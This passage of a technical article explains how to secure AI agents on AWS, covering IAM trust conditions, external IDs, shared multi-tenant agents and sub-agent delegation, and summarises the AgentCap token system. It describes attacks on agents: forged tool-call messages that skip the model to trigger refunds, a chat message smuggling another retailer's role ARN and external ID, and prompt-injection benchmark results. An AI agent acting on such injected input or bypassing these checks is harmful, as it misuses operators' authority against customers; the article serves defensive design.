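| Vercel's harness packages for two coding agents | Code already running in the agent's sandbox | A request from a process that resembled an approved helper | Require a one-time authorization linked to the model's call |

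Google also fixed a related flaw in an optional mode for resuming interrupted work. The flaw let user messages trigger tools directly. The published advisories don't address whether anyone used the flaws in real attacks.

The AWS flaw, CVE-2026-18830, has a severity of 8.6 out of 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, lists the attack as requiring only low privileges and no action from anyone else. AWS fixed the managed service by July 31, 2026, and customers don't need to do anything. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), an attacker could use only the tools configured on the affected harness.

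If the shop had run its support agent on the harness in June, and its chat application had forwarded customers' structured messages without checking them, the laptop's owner could have sent a finished request for `issue_refund` without having to persuade the model. AgentCore would have carried out the request for the right agent and under the right roles, so every trust condition would have matched. The function would have paid the refund because the laptop was in the warehouse.

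The repair didn't extend to Strands, an open-source framework that the researchers say AWS built the harness on. On August 5, The Hacker News found that the main version of the Strands Python code still skipped the model if the latest message contained a tool call. In April, a contributor had proposed removing this shortcut, but the project closed the proposal in June without adopting it. AWS told the researchers that customers are responsible for this behavior.

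The Strands Agents framework's documentation now warns developers, in *Trusted Message History*, to build the message history from their own application's data, not from anything a caller can influence. For applications that must accept a caller's history, it supplies code that removes tool calls from the end. Forged tool results elsewhere in the history would still reach the model and could mislead it.

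AWS's position is reasonable in that a library can't tell which messages an application wrote itself. But few developers would guess that a message can run a tool without going through the model, and they may never see the warning. An application that accepts only plain text from its users and builds the rest of the conversation itself avoids the problem.

CoreBreak does the most damage to agents whose safety depends on instructions to the model or filters on its output, because the attacker bypasses both. Google's flaw was worse in one respect because it could also bypass human approval. But IAM permissions and checks inside a function still apply, whether or not a model made the call.

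### Mistakes in writing the conditions

A mistake in the policy can weaken what the conditions guarantee, and the easiest mistake to make is with wildcards. AWS's *Cross-service confused deputy prevention* calls the full ARN the most effective protection, but suggests patterns such as `arn:aws:bedrock:*:123456789012:*` for customers who don't know it. With the shop's account ID, that pattern would match every Bedrock resource in the account, in every region, including a developer's test agent. Changing `ArnLike` to `ArnEquals` wouldn't make the test stricter, because the two operators behave identically. AWS sees no valid use for wildcards in account or organization IDs.

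If someone puts the role's ARN in an allow statement instead of the agent's, the agent's calls fail, so the shop would soon notice.

Missing keys are harder to notice. A request has no `aws:SourceArn` if a role or user makes it, even when an AWS service is using that role. AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* gives the rule for this case. An operator that requires a match, such as `ArnLike`, is false when the key is missing. A negated operator, such as `ArnNotLike`, is true. The effect on the request depends on whether the statement allows or denies:

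| Statement tests `aws:SourceArn` with | Key has the listed ARN | Key has another ARN | Key is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow, `ArnLike` | Allows | No effect | No effect |
| Allow, `ArnNotLike` | No effect | Allows | **Allows** |
| Deny, `ArnLike` | Denies | No effect | **No effect** |
| Deny, `ArnNotLike` | No effect | Denies | Denies |

The second row is the most dangerous. Suppose an administrator wants every agent except a test agent to be able to call `lookup_order`, and writes an allow statement with `"Principal": "*"` that uses `ArnNotLike` to exclude the test agent. If someone calls the function directly, without going through a service, their request has no `aws:SourceArn`. The condition is then true, so the statement grants access to anyone who calls the function this way.

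A deny with `ArnLike` excludes one agent only as long as Bedrock calls the function under Bedrock's own identity. If the shop moves that agent to AgentCore, the gateway's role makes the call, the request no longer includes the condition key, and the deny stops working. A deny with `ArnNotLike` would instead block the gateway after the move.

After such a move, a team can misread even the correct allow in the first row. The old function policy still appears to admit only the support agent. But in a single account, any role allowed to call Lambda functions, including the gateway's, needs no permission from that policy. The condition therefore no longer restricts anyone, and the team sees no error. To limit callers on AgentCore, the function needs a deny statement that tests `aws:PrincipalArn`.

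Adding `IfExists` to an operator makes the condition true whenever the key is missing. In an allow statement, `ArnLikeIfExists` therefore makes a required source optional. In a deny statement, `ArnNotLikeIfExists` still blocks requests without the key, although its name might suggest that it ignores them. The separate `Null` operator tests whether the key is present.

### Limits for the whole organization

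A company with many accounts can't rely on every team to write these conditions correctly. AWS Organizations, which manages a company's accounts together, lets administrators set limits on all of them. A resource control policy can deny requests from AWS services that are acting for outsiders. This version, adapted from AWS's example for S3, protects the organization's roles:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
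  "Statement": [{
    "Sid": "DenyServicesActingForOutsiders",
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Principal": "*",
    "Action": "sts:AssumeRole",
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "StringNotEqualsIfExists": {
        "aws:SourceOrgID": "o-exampleshop"
      },
      "Null": { "aws:SourceAccount": "false" },
      "Bool": { "aws:PrincipalIsAWSService": "true" }
    }
  }]
}
```

`aws:SourceOrgID` is the ID of the organization that owns the resource the service is acting for. The deny applies only if all three tests are true. The third test limits the deny to calls that a service makes in its own name, so the deny doesn't affect the shop's own users and roles.

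The `Null` test requires `aws:SourceAccount` to be present. Without this test, the policy would also block legitimate services that send no source information, because a negated operator is true when its key is missing. The test uses the account key because an account outside any organization has no organization ID. If it required `aws:SourceOrgID` instead, the deny would not apply to requests made for such an account.

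This policy would have been a useful backstop against a flaw like AppSync's, even for a role whose trust policy had no conditions. However, resource control policies work only with certain services. AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* lists role assumption, S3 and DynamoDB, but according to Native's *AWS RCP Support by Service*, Lambda and Bedrock are still not supported. The policy therefore can't protect `issue_refund` itself.

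Service control policies limit the organization's own users and roles, whichever service they call. They can't stop Bedrock when it acts in its own name, because it is neither a user nor a role in the organization. The two types of policy cover different calls:

| Request | Can a service control policy block it? | Does the resource control policy above block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock assumes `SupportAgentRole` for an outsider's agent | No | Yes |
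| Bedrock assumes `SupportAgentRole` for another of the shop's agents | No | No |
| Bedrock calls `issue_refund` for an outsider's agent | No | No |
| The gateway's role calls `issue_refund` | Yes | No |

According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, these policies don't restrict users or roles in the organization's management account. Resource control policies don't restrict that account's resources either, so the shop should not run agents there. Resource control policies also don't apply to service-linked roles, which AWS services use for their own tasks in a customer's account. AWS recommends testing a resource control policy on individual accounts before applying it to the whole organization, since a mistake could block services everywhere.

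If Bedrock calls `issue_refund` for an outsider's agent, only the function's own policy can stop the call. For a function that many teams share, that policy can test `aws:SourceOrgID` if an administrator writes it with `PutResourcePolicy`. `aws:PrincipalOrgID` tests the caller's organization instead. Bedrock's service principal doesn't belong to the shop's organization, so an allow statement that required `aws:PrincipalOrgID` to match that organization would keep Bedrock from calling the function.

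A service control policy can still restrict who writes function policies. The shop could deny `lambda:AddPermission`, which both ways of writing these policies require, to everyone except the role that deploys reviewed changes. This would stop a developer from adding Bedrock as a trusted service and forgetting the conditions.

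## Using roles in other accounts

So far, `issue_refund` has reached the payment system by assuming `PaymentsRefundRole` in the payments account. The payments team could instead run its own function or agent and let the support account call it. All three arrangements need permission in both accounts, but they differ in how much access the payments team gives the support account.

### Role, function or agent

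| | Assume a role | Call a function | Call an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the payments team controls | The role's trust policy and permissions | The function's policy, code and execution role | The agent's policies, tools and execution role |
| What the support account controls | Which of its identities may assume the role | Which of its identities may call the function | Which of its identities may call the agent |
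| Identity that does the work in the payments account | A session of the role, in the hands of the caller | The function's execution role | The agent's execution role |
| How the payments team withdraws access | Removes the caller from the trust policy | Removes the caller from the function's policy | Removes the caller from the policy of the agent's runtime or endpoint |
| What happens then | Existing credentials work until they expire | The next call fails | The next call fails |

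With a function or an agent, the caller's own role also appears in the payments account, as the principal that makes the call. According to AWS's *Cross account resource access in IAM* (2025), a caller also keeps its own permissions when it uses a resource-based policy but gives them up when it assumes a role. `issue_refund` therefore needs two sets of credentials, one to update the order in the support account and one to pay the refund.

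A function is the best choice for refunds. If the payments team shares a role with the support account, it relies on code in that account to check each refund. If it runs `issue_refund` itself, it controls the checks that protect its own money. A role makes more sense for work that involves several services, or for resources that have no policies of their own. An agent is the hardest of the three to predict, because the caller's text influences what it does, so the payments team should offer one only for tasks that fixed code can't handle.

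AWS is divided into separate partitions, and roles and resource-based policies work across accounts only when both accounts are in the same partition. For example, a payments account in AWS's China regions could not share a role or a function with a support account in the United States.

### Assuming the refund role

If the shop keeps the role, it needs a policy in each account. `IssueRefundRole` needs this statement, to which the shop can add the `lambda:SourceFunctionArn` condition described earlier:

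```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "sts:AssumeRole",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::222222222222:role/PaymentsRefundRole"
}
```

`PaymentsRefundRole` needs this trust policy:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Principal": {
      "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111111111111:role/IssueRefundRole"
    },
    "Action": "sts:AssumeRole"
  }]
}
```

A refund then goes through these steps:

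1. `issue_refund` checks the order and calls `AssumeRole` with the credentials of `IssueRefundRole`. The call includes the ARN of `PaymentsRefundRole` and a session name, such as `refund-4417`.
2. AWS evaluates the first policy in the support account and the second in the payments account. Both have to allow the call.
3. AWS returns an access key ID, a secret access key and a session token.
4. `issue_refund` uses these credentials to send the refund to the payment system. AWS now checks only what `PaymentsRefundRole` may do.
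5. The credentials expire.

AWS states that CloudTrail does not log denied cross-account role requests in the target account. If AWS denies the call in the second step, the payments team won't see the attempt in its own CloudTrail logs, even if someone tries to assume `PaymentsRefundRole` repeatedly.

`issue_refund` already runs under `IssueRefundRole`, so the first step is role chaining (using one role to assume another), which limits the session to one hour. According to AWS's *AssumeRole*, a request for a longer session fails. The minimum is 15 minutes, which is more than enough for a refund.

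The time limit applies to each set of credentials. A thief who copied only the payments credentials would lose access within the hour, but one who controlled `issue_refund` could keep requesting new credentials. A long job, such as matching a month of refunds against bank records, also has to request new credentials as the old ones expire.

### Trusting one role or a whole account

Many trust policies name an account instead of a role:

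```
"Principal": { "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111111111111:root" }
```

AWS explains that this line delegates authority to the whole account, not just its root user, despite the word `root`. The account's administrators then choose which users and roles receive that authority. An administrator of the support account could let `SupportAgentRole` assume `PaymentsRefundRole` directly, bypassing every check in `issue_refund`. The payments team would not have to approve the change and might never learn of it.

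A role can gain access that nobody meant to give it. If a forgotten role in the support account is allowed to call `sts:AssumeRole` on every resource, it can assume `PaymentsRefundRole` as soon as the payments team trusts the support account. The same can happen with Lambda functions. The sample command in AWS's *Granting Lambda function access to other accounts* gives a whole account permission to call a function, so a developer who copies it lets that account's administrators decide who can call the function.

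Naming `IssueRefundRole` restricts the choice to one role, but the payments team still has to trust the support account's administrators because they control who can use that role. They could change its trust policy or pass it to another function.

Naming a role in a trust policy can also break access when that role is replaced. When someone saves the policy, AWS converts the role's ARN to a unique internal ID. If the support team deletes `IssueRefundRole` and creates a new role with the same name, the IDs no longer match and refunds stop until the payments team saves the correct ARN again. AWS does this so that nobody can gain access by recreating a deleted role. Teams whose deployment tools often replace roles can instead trust the account and test `aws:PrincipalArn` in a condition. That condition compares names, so it still works after a replacement, but it also accepts a role that an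 attacker has recreated.

### Limiting a single session

`PaymentsRefundRole` can refund any payment, but each call to `issue_refund` needs to refund only one. The caller can limit the session to that payment by including a session policy in the `AssumeRole` request. The session then has only the permissions that both the role's own policy and the session policy allow.

Suppose the payment system is a web API that uses IAM to check its callers, and order 4417 belongs to payment 8812. `issue_refund` could send this session policy:

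```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "execute-api:Invoke",
    "Resource":
      "arn:aws:execute-api:us-east-1:222222222222:API_ID/prod/POST/payments/8812/refund"
  }]
}
```

The credentials can now refund payment 8812 and do nothing else. They can't refund payment 9001, because the role's policy allows it but the session policy doesn't. If the session policy also allowed deleting payments, the credentials still couldn't delete any, because the role can't. AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* gives a similar example, where a role can read, write and delete files, and a session policy removes the permission to delete. A session policy written into the request can have up to 2,048 characters. The caller can also attach up to 10 existing policies from the role's account, and their ARNs count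 toward the 2,048 characters.

Session policies are useful for agents with many tools. AgentCore can't narrow an agent's execution role for one invocation, so AWS recommends that the agent's code assume a role separately for each tool, with a session policy that covers only that tool. A tool that reads reports might get AWS's ready-made `ReadOnlyAccess` policy as its session policy, even if the role can also write.

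However, the caller decides whether to send a session policy. An attacker who steals the execution role's credentials can assume `PaymentsRefundRole` without one and get all its permissions. A session policy therefore protects against a faulty tool or leaked session credentials, but not against someone who controls the code that requests the session. The payments team should keep the role's permissions narrow even if `issue_refund` always sends a session policy.

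### Tags and source identity

A caller can also attach session tags to a session. Each tag is a name and a value, such as `payment_id` and `8812`, and policies can test it through the condition key `aws:PrincipalTag`. To send tags, `IssueRefundRole` needs the permission `sts:TagSession`, and the trust policy of `PaymentsRefundRole` must also allow it.

With tags, the payments team can enforce a limit that the caller can't leave out. In the role's own policy, it can replace the payment number with a variable:

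```
"Resource":
  "arn:aws:execute-api:us-east-1:222222222222:API_ID/prod/POST/payments/${aws:PrincipalTag/payment_id}/refund"
```

AWS fills in the variable from the session's tag, so a session with no `payment_id` can't refund anything unless the role itself has a tag of that name. Someone who steals a session can refund only one payment, but an attacker who controls `issue_refund` can request a new session for each payment, because the function sets the `payment_id`. The same technique can limit a session to a user's department, as a later section describes.

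Source identity is a single value of 2 to 64 characters that records who or what started the work. The payments team can require one by changing the statement in its trust policy:

```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {
    "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111111111111:role/IssueRefundRole"
  },
  "Action": ["sts:AssumeRole", "sts:SetSourceIdentity"],
  "Condition": {
    "StringLike": { "sts:SourceIdentity": "customer-*" }
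  }
}
```

`IssueRefundRole` also needs the `sts:SetSourceIdentity` permission. `issue_refund` can then send `customer-8120` as the source identity, which appears in the payments account's logs of the session's actions.

Tags and source identity differ in what happens if the session assumes yet another role, such as one in an accounting account:

| Attached to the first session | Does it carry over to the next role? | Can the next request change it? |
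|---|---|---|
| Session policy | No | Yes, by sending a new one |
| Session name | No | Yes, each request needs its own |
| Ordinary session tag | No | Yes |
| Transitive session tag | Yes | No, the request fails |
| Tag on the role itself | No | Yes |
| Source identity | Yes | No, the request fails |

A tag becomes transitive only if the caller marks it as transitive when requesting the session. In AWS's example of a chain of three roles, the first request marks the tags `Star` and `Heart` as transitive. Both reach the third session, but `Sun`, a tag on the second role, doesn't. The third role has a `Star` tag with the value 3, but the inherited value 1 overrides it. A policy that relies on a role's own tags can therefore give the wrong result if callers may set tags with the same names. The trust policy can prevent this by listing the tag names that callers may use.

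The source identity can't be changed once it is set, but it can still be false. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* notes that AWS doesn't control its content, so it's only as reliable as the code that set it. If `issue_refund` took the customer's ID from the model's arguments, a false ID could stay attached to the refund through every account.

### The external ID

The shop owns both accounts. A role that trusts another company creates a new problem, because that company may also work for clients the role's owner doesn't know.

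AWS explains this with a fictional company called Example Corp, which monitors its customers' AWS spending. Without an external ID, the attack goes as follows:

1. A customer creates a role that trusts Example Corp's account and gives Example Corp the role's ARN.
2. A second customer signs up and enters the first customer's ARN as its own. ARNs aren't secret, so the second customer may have found or guessed it.
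3. Example Corp assumes the role and shows the second customer the first customer's data.

Example Corp is the confused deputy here.

To prevent this, Example Corp gives each customer a different external ID, say 12345 for the first and 67890 for the second. The first customer adds a condition to the role's trust policy:

```
"Condition": {
  "StringEquals": { "sts:ExternalId": "12345" }
}
```

Example Corp sends the ID of the customer it is working for. When the second customer enters the first customer's ARN, Example Corp sends the second customer's ID, 67890, with it, and AWS rejects the request.

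Knowing the number 12345 wouldn't give the second customer access, because Example Corp's software chooses which ID to send. AWS therefore doesn't treat the external ID as a secret, and anyone with permission to view the role can read it. A reader could still easily conclude from AWS's documentation that the ID works like a password, because the same guide suggests an identifier "known only by you and the third party", and the reference page for `AssumeRole` mentions a passphrase as a possible value.

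The external ID protects customers only if the provider assigns it. If customers can choose or edit it, the second customer can enter both the ARN and 12345, and the attack works again, as Dileepan and McDowell explain in *Securely Using External ID for Accessing AWS Accounts Owned by Others*. The attack also works if two customers have the same ID. They recommend a long random value for each customer. They also advise providers to try each new role without an external ID and reject the role if that works, because it means the customer forgot to add the condition.

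The external ID doesn't protect against an attacker who breaks into Example Corp, where all the ARNs and IDs are stored together. It also doesn't limit what Example Corp can do with the role, so the customer still has to keep the role's permissions narrow.

### One agent for many retailers

Suppose the shop starts selling its support agent as a service to other retailers, including a bookshop and a bike shop. Each retailer keeps its orders in its own AWS account and creates a role there for the agent's `lookup_order` function. Like Example Corp, the shop gives each retailer an external ID.

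A developer might give `lookup_order` two more arguments, `role_arn` and `external_id`, and put each retailer's values in the agent's instructions for the model to fill in on every call. But someone chatting on the bike shop's website could write a message that contains the bookshop's ARN and external ID and ask the agent to use them. If the model passed those values to the function, the bookshop's role would accept the request because the external ID matched. The external ID would give no protection, because the customer had supplied it.

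Letting the model supply only the ARN is less dangerous, but still a mistake. The bookshop's role would reject the bike shop's external ID, but a role whose owner had forgotten to require an external ID would accept the request. So would any of the shop's own roles that trust `LookupOrderRole` without requiring one.

The function should look up both values itself, using the retailer that the chat application has authenticated:

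```
def retailer_credentials(event):
    retailer_id = event["sessionAttributes"]["retailer_id"]
    retailer = retailers.get_item(
        Key={"retailer_id": retailer_id}
    )["Item"]

    return sts.assume_role(
        RoleArn=retailer["role_arn"],
        ExternalId=retailer["external_id"],
        RoleSessionName="support-agent",
        DurationSeconds=900,
    )["Credentials"]
```

The model can't influence this code as long as no tool changes `retailer_id`. The bike shop could still register the bookshop's ARN when it signs up, but the function would send the bike shop's external ID with it, and AWS would deny the request.

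The function also needs permission to assume roles in accounts that the shop doesn't own. If every retailer gives its role the same name, the policy on `LookupOrderRole` can allow only `arn:aws:iam::*:role/ShopSupportAccess`, which excludes roles such as `PaymentsRefundRole`.

The session name appears in the retailer's logs, so it shouldn't contain anything the retailer has no right to see, such as another client's name.

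### AWS's design for a shared agent

The retailers might also want to call the shop's agent from their own accounts. In June 2026, AWS's *Secure multi-tenant AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resource-based policies* described how a provider can share one agent this way. Its example has two fictional customers. A large retailer wants two of its roles to be able to call the agent from any network. A healthcare company has one role and, for regulatory reasons, allows calls only from its virtual private cloud (VPC), a private network within AWS.

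Each AgentCore runtime has at least one endpoint, an address that leads to a particular version of the agent. AWS checks the policies of both the runtime and the endpoint. When the caller is in another account, both policies must explicitly allow the call, and the caller's role needs an identity-based policy that covers both ARNs. If the provider writes only the runtime's policy, every call from another account fails.

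For the healthcare company, the provider adds an allow for the company's role and a deny to the runtime's policy, and equivalent statements to the endpoint's. If the shop were the provider and the company used account 333333333333, the deny could look like this:

```
{
  "Sid": "BlockClinicFromOtherNetworks",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "bedrock-agentcore:InvokeAgentRuntime",
  "Principal": {
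    "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::333333333333:role/ClinicBillingRole"
  },
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEquals": { "aws:SourceVpc": "CLINIC_VPC_ID" }
  },
  "Resource":
    "arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:us-east-1:111111111111:runtime/RUNTIME_ID"
}
```

When a request comes through a VPC endpoint, a private connection from the company's network to AgentCore, AWS adds the network's ID as `aws:SourceVpc`. A request from a developer's laptop doesn't have this key, and because `StringNotEquals` is a negated operator, the deny blocks that request too. The company doesn't need to add network conditions to its own policies.

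The condition covers only calls to the agent. After a patient's billing question arrives, the agent runs in the provider's account and may send the text to models and tools outside the company's network. The company needs separate assurances about those models and tools.

Some details can trip up a provider who copies the design:

- **ARNs:** `Resource` must contain the exact ARN of the runtime or endpoint, and AgentCore rejects an asterisk. One of the post's sample policies has the wrong account number. The post also writes endpoint ARNs with `runtime-endpoint`, whereas AWS's *Resource-based policies for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* has `endpoint`. It's safest to copy the ARN from the resource itself.
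- **Updates:** A new policy replaces the old one, as with Lambda, so it has to include every customer's statements.
- **Other actions:** AgentCore has separate permissions for streaming connections, for calls on behalf of a named user and for shell commands. The deny above blocks only ordinary calls.

Kamino (2025), in *[Update] I tried Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime after it added support*, tested a similar deny within a single account. The deny blocked an administrator who called the agent from the console, but not a permitted Lambda function. Kamino warns that closing one way of calling an agent can leave another open. In AWS's design, the healthcare company has permission only for ordinary calls, so a deny covering those calls is enough. If the provider later allowed streaming without extending the deny, the company's staff could stream from any network. No customer should get `bedrock-agentcore:*`,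 because it includes the command that BeyondTrust used to take an agent's credentials.

The retailer's roles and the healthcare company's role sign their requests with AWS credentials. A runtime can accept either signed requests or web tokens, but not both. With tokens, the policy has to allow every principal, and AWS rejects callers without a valid token before it evaluates the policy. The policy can't test the caller's account or organization, so it can distinguish customers only by their network.

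### Keeping customers apart inside the agent

AWS's policies control who may call the shared agent and from where. Both customers' calls then go to the same runtime, which uses one execution role. If that role can read a memory store holding both customers' conversations, IAM won't stop the agent from answering the retailer with something it found in a patient's billing query.

The agent's code has to prevent this, and to do so it must first identify the calling customer. AWS's post doesn't explain how to do this. If customers use web tokens, the code can read the customer's ID from the validated token. If they use AWS credentials, the provider could set up a small function for each customer that adds the customer's ID to the request before passing it to the agent. The provider should then let only those functions call the agent, since a customer who could call it directly could claim to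 be someone else.

The code then has to use that ID wherever customers' data could mix:

- Searches of memory and documents should return only the customer's own records.
- Nobody should be able to continue a conversation that another customer started.
- If the code stores temporary credentials for reuse, it should store them separately for each customer. Otherwise, a request from the bike shop could run with credentials for the bookshop's account.

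A single database query without its customer filter can expose another customer's data, so it helps to have IAM enforce part of the separation. For each request, the code can assume a data role with the customer's ID as a session tag, and the role's policy can allow access only to records with that ID. AWS then denies a query that lacks the filter. The execution role must have no direct access to the data, or the query could succeed without the tag.

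The provider can also run a separate runtime for each customer, with its own execution role and memory store. AWS presents the shared design as a way to avoid this duplication, which is a fair reason to share when customers' data is not very sensitive. For a healthcare company's patient records, a separate runtime is probably worth the duplication, because a mistake in the agent's code could then expose only that company's data.

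## Giving permissions to sub-agents

The shop now adds its fraud-checking sub-agent. When a customer asks for a refund, the support agent acts as the supervisor (the agent that hands out work) and asks the sub-agent whether the request looks suspicious. The sub-agent reads the customer's orders before answering, and it never has to pay a refund.

### Calling another agent

On Agents Classic, a sub-agent is a complete agent with its own tools, action groups and knowledge bases, according to AWS's *Use multi-agent collaboration with Amazon Bedrock Agents*. The supervisor's model picks a sub-agent by reading the developer's description of each one's job. To make the call, `SupportAgentRole` needs another statement:

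```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": ["bedrock:GetAgentAlias", "bedrock:InvokeAgent"],
  "Resource":
    "arn:aws:bedrock:us-east-1:111111111111:agent-alias/FRAUD123/ALIAS123"
}
```

`FRAUD123` is the sub-agent's ID, and `ALIAS123` is an alias that points to one of its versions.

AWS's *associate_agent_collaborator* describes the request a developer uses to link the two agents. The request includes the sub-agent's alias, a name, an instruction and whether the sub-agent receives the conversation history. It has no field for permissions, so the sub-agent keeps whatever role its creator gave it. In a walkthrough of the feature, AWS created a new service role for each agent.

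On AgentCore, the sub-agent can have its own runtime, which the supervisor calls as a tool. AWS requires the caller's permission to cover both the runtime and its endpoint:

```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "bedrock-agentcore:InvokeAgentRuntime",
  "Resource": [
    "arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:us-east-1:111111111111:runtime/FRAUD_ID",
    "arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:us-east-1:111111111111:runtime/FRAUD_ID/endpoint/ENDPOINT_ID"
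  ]
}
```

Like any AgentCore agent, the sub-agent runs under its own execution role, which AWS also requires in the managed harness.

Requests can also go through a gateway between the two agents. According to AWS, the gateway can sign the request to the sub-agent with its own role or with the caller's credentials, or it can send a token. Even the caller's credentials only determine whether the runtime accepts the request. The sub-agent's own calls to AWS use its execution role.

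Neither platform compares the sub-agent's role with the supervisor's. If a developer gave the fraud checker a role that allows it to pay refunds, an agent without that permission could call the fraud checker to pay them.

Some frameworks create sub-agents inside the supervisor's own program instead. Everything in one runtime can read the same role's credentials, as BeyondTrust explains, so IAM can't distinguish these sub-agents from their supervisor.

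### The attenuation rule

Attenuation is the rule that whoever passes on authority may pass on only a part of what it holds. If A(x) is the set of things that agent x may do, the rule is:

A(child) ⊆ A(parent)

In a longer chain, each agent's permissions must be a subset of those held by the agent that called it, so no agent can do more than the first one. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, argues for this rule because it keeps a break-in at the edge of a network of agents from spreading.

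Suppose a customer with two orders, 4417 and 4390, asks for a refund on 4417. For this request, the sets could be:

- A(support agent) = {read 4417, read 4390, refund 4417}
- A(fraud checker) = {read 4417, read 4390}

The fraud checker satisfies the rule and can't refund anything. But it would also satisfy the rule with all three permissions, because every set is a subset of itself, so someone still has to decide which permissions its task needs.

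In IAM, the shop can create a `FraudCheckRole` with access to one model, the sub-agent's own logs and `lookup_order`. The fraud checker also needs its own gateway, because the support agent's gateway would let it call `issue_refund`.

### Four ways to limit a sub-agent

| Design | What enforces the limit | What an attacker who took over the fraud checker could do |
|---|---|---|
| One role for both agents | Nothing | Everything the support agent can, including refunds |
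| A separate fixed role | IAM, using the role's policy | Look up any order that `lookup_order` will return |
| A session reduced for each task | IAM, using the role's policy and a session policy | Read the orders that the session covers, until it expires |
| A signed token that can only be narrowed | Whatever checks the token before each call | Make the calls that the token still allows |

Developers can easily share a role between agents by accident. The sample code in Pulumi's *AgentAgentCollaborator* (2026), part of the documentation for a tool that sets up cloud resources, gives a supervisor and its sub-agent the same role. That role can invoke every agent in the account and region. The sub-agent's instructions include "Do what the supervisor tells you to do," but its role would also let it call the supervisor or an unrelated agent. Sharing the role keeps the sample short, and neither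 agent has tools, but a developer who adds tools and keeps the shared role gives both agents the same access.

A fixed role prevents this, but people have to keep it consistent with the supervisor's role. If the shop later takes order access away from the support agent, `FraudCheckRole` keeps that access until someone changes that role too.

A reduced session matches the sub-agent's permissions more closely to its task. This works only if the sub-agent's own execution role has no access to orders and code outside the sub-agent requests the session. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the sub-agent could bypass the session policy.

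Signed tokens put the limits on a sub-agent's permissions in the credential itself. Tomašev and colleagues propose "delegation capability tokens", based on the existing formats Macaroons and Biscuits. Any holder can add a restriction before passing the token on. In the paper's example, a token allows an agent only to read one project's folder on a Google Drive server.

### How AgentCap builds a token chain

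*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) presents a working system of this type. AgentCap places a policy engine and a gateway between agents and their MCP tools. The engine issues a token for a proposed call, and the gateway checks the token before forwarding the call.

The token records the following:

- the token's ID, the agent and the session
- the action, the resource and the purpose that the agent declared
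- the time of issue, the expiry time and the number of calls allowed
- the agent's trust score when the engine issued the token
- other tokens the agent must already hold, and groups of permissions it must not combine
- a link to the audit record of the decision

The engine signs all of this, so any change invalidates the signature. In the paper's sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds, allows one call, and requires the agent to already hold a token for checking the balance.

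Before issuing a token, the engine also checks where sensitive arguments came from. If the recipient of a payment appears only in untrusted text, such as a document the agent has read, the engine refuses. It allows the payment if the recipient also appears in the user's instructions. The model itself declares the purpose of the call, so AgentCap doesn't treat that declaration as proof of good intentions. It only checks that the policy permits that purpose for the action.

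To delegate, an agent signs a child token for a sub-agent. If the support agent had a token for reading orders, the two tokens could look like this:

| Field | Support agent's token | Fraud checker's token | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Read | Read | Must be the same |
| Resource | Orders | Orders | Must be the same |
| Calls allowed | 5 | 3 | Can't increase |
| Expires at | 12:00:30 | 12:00:20 | Can't be later |
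| Further delegations | 2 | 1 | Must decrease |

The child token also contains the parent token's ID and the names of both agents. The policy must explicitly allow agents of the supervisor's type to delegate to agents of the sub-agent's type.

When the fraud checker makes a call, AgentCap works back from its token to the one that the policy engine issued:

1. It verifies the signature on each delegation.
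2. It compares each child token with a copy of its parent's limits, saved at the time of the delegation.
3. It checks that nobody has revoked any token in the chain.
4. It verifies the original token's signature with the policy engine's key.

The gateway also confirms that the fraud checker is the agent named in the token, that the call matches the token's action and resource, and that the token has not expired or reached its call limit. It repeats these checks for every call without reusing earlier results.

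If the fraud checker changed "read" to "refund" in its token, the support agent's signature would no longer match. If an attacker controlled the support agent and had it sign a refund token derived from its own read token, the signature would be valid, but the refund token would fail the check against its parent token's limits.

AgentCap's tokens are less flexible than the Google Drive example because the resource has to stay the same at every step. The support agent can't turn a token for all orders into one for order 4417, so it would need a token for order 4417 from the start.

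### How well AgentCap worked

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two collections of tasks in which hidden text tries to misdirect an agent. AgentDojo has 949 attacked cases in banking, travel, messaging and office work, and InjecAgent has 1,054. They ran two OpenAI models with and without AgentCap, using the same tasks and attacks:

| Model and test | Attacks that succeeded | With AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack | With AgentCap |
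|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5.4, AgentDojo | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o, InjecAgent | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.4, InjecAgent | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 65.4% |

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, it also did better than Progent, a system in which the model writes the security policies itself as it works. Agents using Progent completed 59.6% of tasks under attack, because the policies often blocked legitimate arguments that the model hadn't anticipated.

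The attacks that still worked on GPT-4o either targeted the text of an answer, which a check on tool calls can't stop, or used arguments and data fields that the policy left unprotected.

These are strong results for checking tool calls, but both collections test single agents, so they provide little evidence about delegation. The evidence on delegation comes from small scripted scenarios, in which AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in another session. Each result in the table also comes from a single run. The researchers wrote the policies before the runs and didn't adjust them afterwards, but they could see the user task descriptions when writing them. A shop can't read its customers' requests in advance, so its policies would probably block more legitimate work.

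AgentCap also lowers an agent's trust score after each denied or abnormal call. With the default settings, an agent loses its write permissions after two such calls in a row and all its permissions after three. This contains a hijacked agent quickly, but an attacker could also disable the support agent by repeatedly provoking forbidden calls.

### What common frameworks provide

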